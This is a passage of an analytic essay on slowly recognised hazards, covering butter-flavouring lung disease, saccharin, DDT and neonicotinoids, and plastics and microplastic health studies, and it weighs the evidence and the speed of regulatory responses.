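National limits took much longer. In 2016, NIOSH recommended a limit for diacetyl of 5 parts per billion over a working day. According to AIHA (2016), an association of workplace health specialists, 45 years of exposure at that level should reduce lung function below normal in no more than one extra worker in 1,000. The average in the Missouri mixing room had been over 6,000 times higher. NIOSH cannot enforce its recommendation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could enforce a limit, but it has no specific standard for diacetyl. OSHA's *Flavorings-Related Lung Disease*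 refers employers to their general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Britain has had a limit since 2018. *Exposure to diacetyl vapour in food and drink manufacture*, guidance from the safety regulator HSE, gives it as 20 parts per billion over eight hours.

Some manufacturers meanwhile switched to a related compound, 2,3-pentanedione, which they assumed was safer. *Still Searching for Better Butter Flavoring* (Potera, 2012) reported rodent studies suggesting that it may damage the airways just as badly. These manufacturers had just seen what could happen when nobody tested a flavouring by inhalation, yet they adopted another without first establishing whether it was safe to inhale.

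The danger is not limited to artificial chemicals. Diacetyl occurs naturally, and roasting and grinding coffee beans releases its vapour even without added flavouring. Breathing large amounts of it harmed the popcorn workers. CDC had no evidence of a risk to people who made or ate microwave popcorn at home.

### Saccharin and the rats

Saccharin, discovered in 1879, is a sweetener rather than a flavouring, but the 1958 law covers it too. In 1977 Canadian researchers reported that male rats developed bladder tumours on a diet of 5 percent saccharin, with exposure beginning before birth. The FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

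Scientists later worked out why the rats had developed tumours. Very large doses of sodium saccharin change the make-up of a rat's urine. Male rats have concentrated, high-protein urine, and under these conditions calcium phosphate forms tiny crystals. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, so for most of the rat's life, cells die and others divide to replace them. Each division is another chance for a copying error that can lead to cancer.

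Human urine contains far less protein than rat urine and is less concentrated, so it does not form the crystals that injure the rat's bladder and make its lining constantly regrow. Saccharin does not cause the tumours by attacking DNA directly. If it did, small doses would also be a worry. Studies found no clear rise in bladder cancer among people who used a lot of saccharin. In 2000 the US government took it off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the requirement for a warning label.

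*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, counts saccharin among only four genuine false alarms out of 88 alleged ones. The saccharin alarm lasted 23 years. Officials in 1977 had a real result in animals and no explanation for it, so it would be wrong to call them foolish.

 The alarm also cost less than it might have, because Congress let people go on buying saccharin while the research continued.

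### Seven flavourings withdrawn in 2018

In October 2018, the FDA withdrew approval from seven synthetic flavourings after environmental and consumer groups petitioned against them. Six had caused cancer in laboratory animals at high doses: benzophenone, ethyl acrylate, methyl eugenol, myrcene, pulegone and pyridine. The FDA said that these six were unlikely to harm anyone at the levels people ate, but that the Delaney clause required it to withdraw approval. It withdrew approval for the seventh, styrene, because the industry had stopped using it. Companies had two years to change their recipes.

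The decision did not cover the same compounds where they occur naturally, so manufacturers can still use extracts of mint, which contains pulegone, and hops, which contain myrcene. If the synthetic versions were dangerous in tiny amounts, the natural ones would be too, so the withdrawals cannot have done much for public health. Nobody has shown that the six compounds are harmless to people, so this was not a false alarm in the same sense as saccharin. The FDA judged the risk very small, but the clause does not let it act on that judgement.

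### Whether flavour makes people overeat

A more serious worry is that people may eat too much cheap, calorie-rich food because flavourings make it more appealing, as intended. The damage would appear decades later as obesity, diabetes and heart disease. Toxicologists would not detect it by feeding the flavouring to rats and looking for tumours.

The best-known evidence comes from a trial that Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. For two weeks they were offered ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and for the other two weeks minimally processed food, in random order. The meals offered in both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories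 a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and they lost the same amount on the minimally processed diet.

In a 2025 trial, Samuel Dicken and colleagues in London gave 55 adults a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, both designed to follow British dietary guidelines. People lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. In another 2025 trial, Jessica Preston and colleagues in Denmark found that 43 young men put on about a kilogram more fat on ultra-processed food than on minimally processed food, even with calories held equal. If that result holds up, overeating cannot fully explain why people gain fat on ultra-processed food.

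None of these trials can show what flavourings do, because the diets differed in too many other ways. Ultra-processed food is often softer, so people eat it faster, and it tends to have more calories per mouthful. Hall's participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against the idea that they ate more because the food tasted better. To isolate the effect of flavourings, researchers would have to serve the same meals with and without them, long enough to see a change in weight. Even then, a flavouring that leads people to eat more crisps might also help them eat more of healthier foods such as lentils.

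### Reforming the exemption

On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it whenever they conclude that a substance is generally recognised as safe. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that critics have long called the exemption for such substances a loophole that let thousands of unvetted ingredients into food. The proposal reverses the FDA's earlier view that compulsory notices would take too many resources, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026). In early December it was still a proposal, with public comments due by the 9th.

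The change is smaller than it sounds, because companies could still sell a substance before the FDA had reviewed the notice. Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that even a firm that failed to notify could keep its product on the market, though the FDA would be more likely to investigate. Companies would have a year to send in shorter filings for the thousand or more substances already in use. In *Self-GRAS No More* (2026), the law firm AGG expects a serious legal challenge.

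With compulsory notices, the FDA would at least know what is in the food supply. A notice would describe how a company makes and uses an ingredient and how much of it people are likely to eat, according to National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). Notices would not have protected the popcorn workers, because the FDA already knew about diacetyl and was right that people could safely eat it.

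### A poor example of slow poison

The proven victims of artificial flavours were factory workers, some of whom fell ill within months. People who cite these flavours as a warning usually mean that a chemical slowly poisons those who eat it, but there is little evidence for that. The workers' disease went unrecognised for years because it looked like asthma and because the safety checks covered eating the flavourings rather than inhaling them. This was a failure of foresight, but an ordinary inhalation test might have prevented it, and once doctors had found the pattern, the factory reduced exposure in less than two years.

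The dietary worry would fit the pessimistic argument much better, because it involves an immediate benefit, a slow and scattered harm, and an industry heavily invested in the product. If researchers show that added flavour is a substantial cause of obesity, artificial flavours will become one of the argument's strongest examples. Researchers have not shown this so far, and it would be circular to use an unproven harm as evidence that people fail to foresee harms.

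## DDT and the pesticides that followed it

DDT saved millions of people from malaria and typhus, but it also helped wipe out the peregrine falcon in the eastern United States. Two government biologists warned in 1946 that it could kill wildlife, but the United States did not ban most uses until 1972. Pesticides support the pessimistic argument much better than artificial flavours do, because the harm was real and widespread and the response took decades. But the biologists' warning did not describe how DDT would do most of its damage, so a refusal to listen does not fully explain the delay.

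### What DDT achieved

A chemist first made DDT in 1873 with no use in mind. Nobody knew that it killed insects until the Swiss chemist Paul Müller tested it in 1939. *DDT*, a chapter by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues in the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies, describes how a typhus outbreak made the insecticide famous. Typhus, which is spread by lice, broke out in Naples in October 1943. Health teams treated 1.3 million people with DDT in three weeks, and by January 1944 they had the epidemic under control.

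Malaria was a much bigger target. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest, and one coat could last six months or more. They did not have to kill every mosquito, because the malaria parasite takes about 12 days to reach a mosquito's salivary glands, and only a mosquito that lives that long can pass it on. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, 0.9¹², or 28 percent, survive 12 days. If sprayed walls cut daily survival to 70 percent, only 0.7¹², or 1.4 percent, survive that long. Tripling the daily death rate therefore removes about 95 percent of the mosquitoes that would have lived long enough to spread the disease.

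The results were sometimes spectacular. Sri Lanka had about 2.8 million cases of malaria in 1946 and 17 in 1963.

The most quoted estimate of the lives DDT saved, 500 million, is not credible. It appears in an American National Academy of Sciences report from the early 1970s, which says that DDT prevented that many malaria deaths in little more than two decades. That would be roughly 25 million a year, equal to about half of all deaths worldwide. Even DeGregori (1998), who defends DDT in the lecture *Counter to Conventional Wisdom*, suspects a misprint and suggests that 50 million would still be extraordinary.

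Officials in India estimated about 800,000 malaria deaths a year before the spraying and recorded almost none by the mid-1960s. Preventing that many deaths each year for fifteen years would save 12 million lives, though drugs and drainage prevented some of them. This rough calculation makes a worldwide total in the tens of millions plausible. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimates that all work against malaria since 2000 has saved 14 million lives, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *WHO prequalifies first ever malaria treatment for newborns* (2026).

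### The warnings

The US Fish and Wildlife Service began testing DDT on wildlife in the mid-1940s. In 1946 two of its biologists, Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, advised using less than 0.2 pounds an acre to protect fish and less than 2 pounds to protect birds. This was a good early warning, because it identified the hazard and roughly how much DDT would cause harm. But Cottam and Higgins treated DDT as an ordinary poison, whose effect depends on how much lands on a field, so a farmer who followed their advice and sprayed lightly would have thought the birds were safe.

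Bouwman and colleagues call the early instructions for using DDT "staggeringly indiscriminate" because they included dusting people and food. Regulators did bar it from the inside of dairies in 1948. Müller won the Nobel Prize that year, and the presentation speech praised DDT for lasting so long. It also mentioned that flies were already becoming resistant, but only as a reason to invent more insecticides.

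During the 1950s chemists developed instruments that could detect tiny traces of pesticides such as DDT in animals. The biologist Rachel Carson gathered the evidence in *Silent Spring* (1962), which led President Kennedy to order an investigation. Sweden banned most uses of DDT around 1970, and the United States followed in 1972.

The American ban came 26 years after the Fish and Wildlife Service's caution and ten years after Carson's book. Those figures somewhat exaggerate the delay. American use peaked in 1959 and had fallen by more than four-fifths by the time of the ban, partly because DDT no longer worked well on many pests. The European Environment Agency lists DDT among the hazards for which there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". That judgement is fair for the years after about 1960 but harder to defend for 1946, when nobody had shown that small doses could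 build up to lethal ones.

People noticed the harm from DDT as quickly as they did partly through luck. Bouwman and colleagues compare DDT with PCBs, industrial chemicals that went into production earlier but that scientists recognised as pollutants later. DDT harmed birds, which many people enjoy watching. PCBs did their worst damage to seals, which only fishermen saw regularly and mostly considered pests.

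### From lake water to grebes

The first documented case of pesticides like DDT harming a bird population was at Clear Lake in northern California, according to Suchanek's *Clear Lake*. Clouds of gnats annoyed visitors, so local authorities treated the lake with DDD, a close relative of DDT, in 1949, 1954 and 1957. Before then, about 1,000 pairs of grebes, diving birds that eat fish, had nested there.

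The treatments had raised the concentration of DDD in the water to at most about 0.02 parts per million. In 1960 the state biologists Eldridge Hunt and Arthur Bischoff reported about 5 parts per million in plankton, between 40 and 2,500 in the fat of the fish, and about 1,600 in the fat of dead grebes.

The last figure is 80,000 times the first, but it is the concentration in fat, where these chemicals collect, not in the whole bird. When MacGregor tested fish from Santa Monica Bay, for example, five samples had 63 to 1,030 parts per million of DDT residues in the liver but only 12 to 57 in the fillet. If fat made up a tenth of a grebe's weight and held nearly all its DDD, the whole bird would have contained about 160 parts per million, still 8,000 times the level in the water.

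Cox (1972), in *DDT in Marine Plankton and Fish in the California Current*, names the properties that let DDT spread and accumulate: it moves easily through the environment, resists breakdown and binds to living material. Plankton take it up from the water. A fish then eats many times its own weight in plankton, burns most of that food for energy, and keeps much of the chemical in its fat. A grebe does the same with the fish. Once an animal's intake and losses balance, the concentration in its body is

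*C*(eater) = *C*(food) × *fa*/*k*

where *f* is the weight of food it eats each day as a share of its own weight, *a* is the share of the chemical that it absorbs, and *k* is the share of its store that it gets rid of each day. Suppose that a fish eats 2 percent of its weight a day, absorbs half the chemical and loses 0.1 percent of its store. The fish ends up with ten times the concentration in its food, and a bird with the same rates that eats such fish ends up with a hundred times. If the fish lost 10 percent of its store a day instead, it would end up with only a tenth of the concentration in its food, and the chemical would fade out along the chain.

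At the slower rate of loss, the fish takes almost two years to reach half its final level, so a laboratory test lasting a few weeks would have missed nearly all of the build-up.

Time's *Return of the Grebe* reports that the grebes died by the hundreds, that thousands of their eggs never hatched, and that observers saw only one young bird at the lake between 1958 and 1963. Mercury pollution may have contributed. The local authority then switched to methyl parathion, an insecticide that breaks down quickly. Recovery could be quick where a chemical did not persist in the habitat. *Insecticide contaminations in wetland habitats and their effects on fish-eating birds* (1966) reports that another insecticide, toxaphene, killed more than 1,100 birds at the Tule Lake wildlife refuge, also in California, between 1960 and 1962. Farmers had used it for only three years, and by 1962 researchers could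 no longer find it in the marsh.

DDT breaks down into DDE, which makes female birds of prey lay eggs with shells so thin that the parents crush them. Nobody had predicted this in 1946, and counting dead birds after a spraying would not have revealed it, because the adults looked healthy. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe measured old eggs from collections and found that peregrine shells had suddenly become thinner in the late 1940s.

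### How heavy use defeats itself

Insects become resistant to a poison because it kills the ones that are not. Suppose that one fly in a million carries a gene that protects it completely from DDT, and that each spraying kills 90 percent of the other flies. The resistant flies then become ten times as common relative to the rest with every spraying:

ratio after *n* sprayings = starting ratio ÷ *s*ⁿ

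where *s* is the share of ordinary flies that survive a spraying, here 0.1. After six sprayings, half the flies are resistant, and the seventh kills fewer than half of them. If each spraying killed only 50 percent of ordinary flies, resistance would take about 20 sprayings to reach the same point. If it killed 99 percent, three would be enough. The more thoroughly people spray, the sooner spraying stops working.

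Real insect populations usually take longer to become resistant, because some insects fly in from unsprayed places and breed with the survivors, and a resistance gene can be a disadvantage when there is no insecticide around. But farmers sprayed far more DDT than malaria teams did, and this also exposed mosquitoes near their fields. Each farmer benefited from spraying, while resistance harmed everyone who relied on DDT, including people at risk of malaria.

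People foresaw the problem of resistance. In 1914 Axel Melander, an American entomologist, asked whether insects could become resistant to sprays, and he had evidence that some already were. By 1951 researchers had reported resistance to DDT among mosquitoes. The World Health Organization launched its global campaign against malaria in 1955 partly in the hope of finishing before resistance spread. It abandoned the goal of eradication in 1969, partly because of resistance.

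### Daughters exposed before birth

A possible harm to people took much longer to appear. Between 1959 and 1967, when DDT use was high, researchers followed 20,754 pregnancies in and around Oakland, California, and stored samples of the mothers' blood. The women gave birth to 9,300 daughters, according to the Endocrine Society's *Fifty year-long study first to directly connect breast cancer risk*. Decades later, Barbara Cohn and her colleagues identified 118 daughters who had developed breast cancer by age 52 and compared them with 354 daughters of the same ages who had not.

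The researchers then measured DDT in the mothers' stored blood. *DDT Exposure in Utero and Breast Cancer* (2015) reports that, for one form of the chemical, daughters of the most exposed quarter of mothers had 3.7 times the odds of breast cancer of daughters of the least exposed quarter. The mothers' age, weight, race, blood fats and history of breast cancer did not explain the difference.

The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 118 cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 9.0. A scientist at the American Cancer Society warned in KQED's *Oakland Researchers Link Prenatal Exposure to DDT to Higher Breast Cancer Risk* that there may be few chances to repeat the study, because few other places have stored blood from so many pregnancies. Cohn told KQED she did not want to be alarmist.

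An earlier result from the same project also warrants caution. Cohn, Wolff and colleagues (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women*, compared 129 of the mothers who developed breast cancer before 50 with 129 who did not. They reported a fivefold risk among women who had been young when DDT came into use. Tarone (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, objected that the higher risk appeared only within one age group, and only after the researchers adjusted for a second form of DDT.

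Studies of exposure in adulthood have found little association between DDT and breast cancer. *Endocrine-disrupting chemicals and breast cancer* pools 24 studies of the main form of DDT and gives an odds ratio of 1.22, but the individual studies disagree widely. Most of the research measured DDT in women's blood at diagnosis, which provides little information about their exposure in the womb. Exposure before birth could plausibly have an effect, because daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, also have a higher risk of breast cancer. However, the evidence linking prenatal DDT exposure to breast cancer still comes mainly from one group of families.

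No test before DDT went on sale could have shown this harm in people, because the daughters had to reach middle age first. An animal test could have raised suspicion. In 1950 two American zoologists reported that DDT stunted the testes and combs of young cockerels, much as a female hormone would. This finding was a reason to study DDT's hormonal effects, but nobody could have used it to predict breast cancer in women fifty years later.

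### Did banning DDT cost millions of lives?

DeGregori argues that the American movement against DDT had a "devastating effect" on poor people elsewhere. Some critics go further and blame the 1972 ban for millions of deaths from malaria.

The evidence does not support the claim that the 1972 American ban on DDT brought malaria back. The ban exempted public health uses, and American factories went on making DDT for about another decade. The World Health Organization had given up on eradicating malaria three years before the ban. Malaria returned to Sri Lanka in the late 1960s, with hundreds of thousands of cases, after the authorities cut back spraying because the disease had almost disappeared. Most of tropical Africa, where malaria killed the most people, was never part of the eradication campaign. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, has also allowed countries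 to use DDT against disease since it came into force in 2004.

A narrower complaint has more merit. A 1991 report from the American national academies, which DeGregori quotes, found that the loss of cheap American DDT had hurt malaria control around the world, and that later insecticides were more expensive and more toxic. South Africa ran into trouble after it stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides. A mosquito that had become resistant to pyrethroids, but not to DDT, returned to the country, and by 2000 there were more than 60,000 malaria cases a year. Cases fell after the government went back to DDT, though new drugs also helped.

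That outbreak killed hundreds of people, a serious loss but far short of millions. Bouwman and colleagues consider the situation unique to South Africa, and in many other countries DDT no longer killed the mosquitoes. Banning DDT on farms may have kept it useful against malaria for longer, because fewer mosquitoes were exposed to it.

The farm bans also helped birds. Surveyors counted 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the United States outside Alaska in 1963, and the government estimated more than 71,000 pairs in 2019. Known pairs of peregrines rose from 324 in 1975 to at least 2,000 across North America. DeGregori doubts that DDT caused the birds' earlier decline, but when researchers fed DDE to captive kestrels, the kestrels laid eggs with the same thin shells. The release of thousands of captive-bred falcons and laws against shooting eagles also contributed to the recovery.

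### Did regulators catch the next problem sooner?

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant takes up into its sap, so insects that feed on the plant die. Farmers can coat the seed instead of spraying the field, which was expected to cause less pollution. French authorities approved one of them, imidacloprid, for sunflower seed in 1993. Farmers first used it in 1994, and that year beekeepers reported that bees were not returning to their hives.

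In *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees*, Maxim and van der Sluijs trace the dispute that followed. Beekeepers in affected areas reported losing 40 to 70 percent of their sunflower honey. Those figures came partly from conversations with 20 beekeepers, so they were enough to justify an investigation but not to establish the cause. Bayer, the manufacturer, said its own trials showed no risk.

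Bayer's method could detect imidacloprid in plants only above 10 parts per billion. A French technical centre had estimated that testing nectar would require a detection limit of about 1.4, but the agriculture ministry told public scientists that the lowest possible limits were not useful. More sensitive methods later found 1.6 to 1.9 parts per billion in sunflower nectar and usually 2 to 4 in pollen, amounts too low for Bayer's method to detect. As with the popcorn workers, the original safety judgement had overlooked how the bees were exposed to the chemical.

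France banned the sunflower treatment in January 1999, before scientists had proved harm. This was five years after the first warning, far quicker than the response to DDT. France banned the maize treatment in 2004. In 2013 the European Union restricted three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned their outdoor use. The outdoor ban came 24 years after the beekeepers' reports, almost as slow as the American response to DDT. Van der Sluijs's *EU Ban on Neonics Too Little Too Late* reports that Carson had warned about plants that carry poison in their sap as early as 1962.

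Scientists still disagree about the size of the harm. French bees kept falling ill after the sunflower ban, perhaps because of treated maize, residues in soil or another insecticide. In *Three years of banning neonicotinoid insecticides based on sub-lethal effects*, Blacquière and van der Steen (2017) argue that declines in bees do not match the timing of neonicotinoid use. That is a reasonable objection to blaming neonicotinoids for every decline, but it does not show that they are safe for bees that feed on treated crops.

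The bans are also incomplete. Romania has issued 57 emergency permits for banned neonicotinoids since 2014, according to campaigners quoted in Euractiv Romania's *Curtea de Apel Cluj anulează derogările pentru neonicotinoide. Decizia nu e definitivă*. A Romanian court annulled the latest permits in 2026, though the government could still appeal. Euronews' *Emergency farming law* (2026) reported that the French parliament was again debating the return of two banned insecticides in July. One was acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU still allows. On 1 December the European Parliament's environment committee voted against allowing higher residues of it in foods such as honey and plums, according to *Acetamiprid in food* (2026), a press release from the campaign group PAN Europe.

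The United States still permits neonicotinoids on many crops. In 2020, an environmental group asked the Environmental Protection Agency to stop allowing residues of five of them in food, and it sued in 2025 because the agency had not given a final answer. Under a settlement proposed in August 2026, the agency would have to decide by 30 April 2027. National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Comment on Draft Settlement Agreement Resolving Unreasonable Delay Claim* (2026) describes a complete ban as unlikely.

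### The last users of DDT

The world's use of DDT against disease fell from 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023, according to *DDT*, a 2025 review by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used it in 2023. India, by far the largest user, planned to stop using it in 2025 but to keep making it for export.

Resistance was a major cause of the decline. Ethiopia, for example, changed insecticides in 2009 because its main malaria mosquito had become resistant to DDT. For the countries that still use DDT, cost is a major obstacle to switching. Van den Berg and colleagues calculate that the newest insecticides would make indoor spraying 16 to 24 percent more expensive per person protected, and South Africa pays for its spraying without foreign aid. Malaria still killed about 610,000 people worldwide in 2024, so a programme that avoids DDT but protects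 fewer people as a result could easily do more harm than good.

Members of the Stockholm Convention now accept DDT only "in very specific settings" and will review the need for it again in 2027, according to the Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*. One of the approved replacements for indoor spraying is clothianidin, a neonicotinoid. The EU has banned its use in fields to protect bees, which are much less likely to come into contact with it when it is sprayed indoors.

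## Plastics and plastic waste

Manufacturers wanted plastic because it lasts, which is also why about nine-tenths of the plastic made by 2015 still existed then, in use or as waste. In 1972, two American oceanographers reported plastic floating far out in the Atlantic and predicted that the amount would grow. It did, and well over nine-tenths of all plastic has been made since their paper. Of the four usual examples, plastic is the pessimistic argument's best case of people failing to deal with a problem they knew about. It is a much weaker example of a hidden poison, because nobody has yet shown how much plastic particles harm human health.

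### A material that does not rot

The first successful plastic came partly from a shortage of ivory. In the 1860s an American maker of billiard tables offered $10,000 for a substitute, and the inventor John Wesley Hyatt came up with celluloid, made from treated cotton and camphor. Celluloid never made very good billiard balls, but it replaced ivory and tortoiseshell in combs, piano keys and knife handles. Hunters still went on killing elephants for their tusks throughout the twentieth century.

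Mass production of plastics from oil and gas began around 1950. Plastic replaced glass, which is heavy and breaks, and metal, which often rusts. Hospitals came to depend on sterile plastic syringes and blood bags. Plastic film keeps air and germs off meat and stops vegetables drying out, so less food spoils. This benefit is easy to exaggerate. The British charity WRAP concluded in 2022 that selling some fruit and vegetables loose would reduce food waste, because shoppers would buy only what they needed.

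Most plastics consist of very long chains, usually of carbon atoms. Microbes rot wood and cotton with enzymes that cut the chains in those materials, but hardly any microbes can cut the chains in polyethylene, the most common plastic. Sunlight makes plastic brittle, so it breaks into smaller pieces, which are still plastic. Anyone can pick up a one-centimetre cube of polyethylene from a beach, but if it breaks into cubes a hundredth of a millimetre across, there are (10 ÷ 0.01)³, or a billion, of them, and nobody can collect them.

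### What became of it all

The best account of the world's plastic is *Production, use, and fate of all plastics ever made* (Geyer, Jambeck and Law, 2017). It divides the amount made each year among eight kinds of use and estimates how long each kind of product lasts before people throw it away. Packaging typically lasts less than a year, and building materials last for decades.

Plastic production rose from 2 million tonnes in 1950 to 380 million in 2015. It grew 8.4 percent a year, doubling about every nine years, as in the earlier worked example of entrenchment. Output is now more than 400 million tonnes a year, half of it for single-use items, according to *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks* (Millard, 2026). Harvard Health's *Microplastics* puts the single-use share at about 40 percent.

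By 2015, people had made 8.3 billion tonnes of plastic, including additives such as softeners and flame retardants, and 2.5 billion tonnes were still in use. Of the 6.3 billion tonnes of waste, people had recycled 9 percent and burned 12 percent. The other 79 percent was in landfills, dumps or the open environment. Geyer and colleagues could not separate the amounts in each of these places, although plastic does far less damage in a well-run landfill than in a river.

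The 9 percent recycling rate covers all plastic waste since 1950, and almost nobody recycled plastic before 1980. Geyer and colleagues estimated a rate of 18 percent for 2014, excluding textiles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated 9 percent for 2019, not counting material that recyclers collected and then discarded.

Much of the plastic already made has yet to become waste. In 2015, 146 million tonnes of plastic went into packaging, and 141 million tonnes of plastic packaging became waste. Builders used 65 million tonnes of plastic that year, but only 12 million tonnes of building plastic became waste, because it dated from decades when production was much lower. Pipes and window frames made today will need disposal decades from now, when it will be too late to change how they were made.

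### Pellets in the Sargasso Sea

In 1972 Edward Carpenter and Kenneth Smith reported in *Science* that their nets had picked up plastic across the western Sargasso Sea, in the Atlantic, at an average of about 3,500 pieces per square kilometre. They wrote that the number of particles would rise if plastic production grew and disposal methods stayed the same. They also suggested that plastic might be a source of the PCBs in sea life.

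The paper correctly predicted that plastic would accumulate and identified the cause, but its evidence of harm was weaker. The pieces weighed 290 grams per square kilometre, about as much as two apples, and the link to PCBs was a guess. The paper gave governments good reason to fund more research and stop factories spilling plastic, but little reason to restrict a useful material.

Many of the pieces were pellets, the raw material that factories melt down to make products. Pellet pollution later declined, though consumer plastic remained. Companies had a reason to stop losing pellets they had paid for, and they could find the leaks at a limited number of plants and ports. Jan van Franeker and Kara Lavender Law reported in 2015 that the amount of pellets in the stomachs of North Sea fulmars, a kind of seabird, had fallen by about three-quarters since the 1980s.

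In 2004 Richard Thompson and colleagues called the smallest fragments microplastics, the name most people now use. They found them in sand and mud around Britain, then examined plankton samples that ships had collected since the 1960s and found more plastic in the later ones. Researchers could have examined those samples years earlier, so the 32-year gap between the 1972 and 2004 papers was partly because they hadn't looked.

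Thompson's team were trying to explain why there was less plastic at sea than people expected, and the question is still not settled. Geyer and colleagues cite an estimate that 4 to 12 million tonnes entered the sea in 2010 alone. Ferrari (2025) gives an estimate of only 2.5 million tonnes afloat in 2023, though this is more than ten times the 2005 figure. Most of the missing plastic has probably sunk, washed ashore or broken into pieces too small for nets to catch, but the estimate of how much enters the sea may also be too high.

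### What the industry said about recycling

In 2020 an investigation by the American broadcasters NPR and PBS found documents showing that the plastics industry had doubted recycling from early on. A 1973 report for industry executives described recycling as costly and sorting as infeasible, and a speaker in 1974 seriously doubted that recycling would ever pay. By the late 1980s several states and cities were considering bans on plastic products. The industry responded with advertisements promoting recycling, and in 1988 it introduced a triangle of arrows with a number inside. The number only identifies the type of plastic, but many people take the symbol to mean that an item is recyclable. Larry Thomas, who once led the industry's trade association, told NPR that if the public believed in recycling, it would worry less about the environment.

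The plastics industry's doubts about recycling in 1974 do not prove that every later promise was a lie. Technology might have improved, companies paid for some recycling plants, and drinks bottles recycle fairly well. But the industry had reason to think recycling would stay marginal, so it should not have offered recycling as the answer to plastic waste. California sued ExxonMobil in 2024, alleging that it had misled the public, and the company blamed the state's recycling system.

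The difficulty is partly chemical. Different plastics do not mix well when melted, and dirt and additives lower the quality further, so the product usually sells for less than new plastic. Even without any loss of quality, a low recycling rate achieves little. If people recycle a share *r* of plastic each time they finish with it, one tonne of new plastic provides

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

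tonnes of products in the long run. At 18 percent, a tonne does the work of 1.22 tonnes, which reduces the need for new plastic by at most 18 percent. At the average growth rate since 1950, rising demand would cancel that saving in about two and a half years. At 90 percent, a tonne would do the work of ten, but no country has come near that for plastic as a whole.

### Animals and factory workers

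Plastic harms wildlife. Seals and turtles get tangled in nets and packing straps, and many animals swallow pieces that block or pierce the gut. In 2018 Chris Wilcox and colleagues used post-mortems of sea turtles to estimate that a turtle with 14 pieces of plastic in its gut had about a 50 percent chance of dying from them. The study drew on stranded turtles, which may differ from those at sea. It is also harder to show that plastic has reduced a whole species than that it kills individual animals.

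As with butter flavouring, some of the clearest human victims were factory workers. In January 1974 the American company B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. The cause was vinyl chloride, the gas used to make the plastic PVC. Within about 15 months American regulators lowered the legal exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. Chemical companies had kept secret earlier evidence from experiments on rats, but the government acted quickly once doctors could connect an unusual disease to a single workplace.

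It is much harder to find out what small particles do to everyone else, because nearly everybody encounters them and the diseases they might cause are common anyway.

### Plastic in the arteries

In the most alarming study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Raffaele Marfella and colleagues looked for plastic in fatty deposits that surgeons in Italy had removed from patients' neck arteries. They followed 257 patients for an average of 34 months. Of the 150 with detectable plastic, 30 had a heart attack, had a stroke, or died, compared with 8 of the 107 without it.

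The raw risk was therefore 20 percent for patients with plastic in their plaques and 7.5 percent for the others, about 2.7 times as high. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar differences, the researchers estimated that the risk was 4.5 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 10.3). Only 38 patients had one of these outcomes, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. People whose plaques contained plastic might have differed in other ways, such as diet or how advanced their disease was. *Microplastics and Nanoplastics in the Human Diet*, a 2026 review, warns that the study cannot rule this out.

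According to Mother Jones' *Scary Findings on Microplastics in Our Bodies May Be Flawed* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation, critics also objected that the team had not tested blank samples from the operating room. A blank is handled the same way but contains no tissue, so any plastic in it must have come from the surroundings. But random contamination would not explain the result, since it should have affected patients who later fell ill and those who stayed well about equally.

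A more serious possibility is that fat registered as plastic in the test. To measure plastic, researchers dissolve the tissue with chemicals, heat what remains until it turns to vapour, and identify the molecules in the vapour. Polyethylene and fat both contain long carbon chains and can give off some of the same molecules. If fattier plaques are more dangerous and also register as containing more plastic, the test could produce a link between plastic and heart attacks even if plastic had no effect. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Italian study, but a repeat would need to rule it out.

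Other teams have reported similar links. *Micro- and Nanoplastics as Emerging Cardiovascular Risk Factors*, another 2026 review, reports that people with more severe heart disease had more plastic in their blood, and that people with more PVC had worse outcomes after heart attacks. These results make the link more plausible, but PVC is one of the plastics that this kind of test can confuse with fat.

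### Plastic in the brain

A second famous study, *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains* (Nihart, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), drew more criticism. It measured plastic in tissue from autopsies in New Mexico. The median concentration in the brain was 3,345 micrograms per gram in people who died in 2016 and 4,917 in those who died in 2024. Livers and kidneys from 2024 had about 400. At the 2024 concentration, a typical brain of 1,400 grams would contain about 7 grams of plastic, roughly the weight of a plastic spoon.

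The median for 12 people with dementia was 26,076. Nihart and colleagues did not conclude that plastic causes dementia, because dementia damages the barrier between blood and brain, which could let more particles in.

Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025) argued in a formal reply in the same journal that much of this "plastic" was probably fat. They said the brain is about 60 percent fat, while the liver and kidneys are usually below 5 percent. Rising obesity could also explain why the readings rose in brains and livers but not in kidneys.

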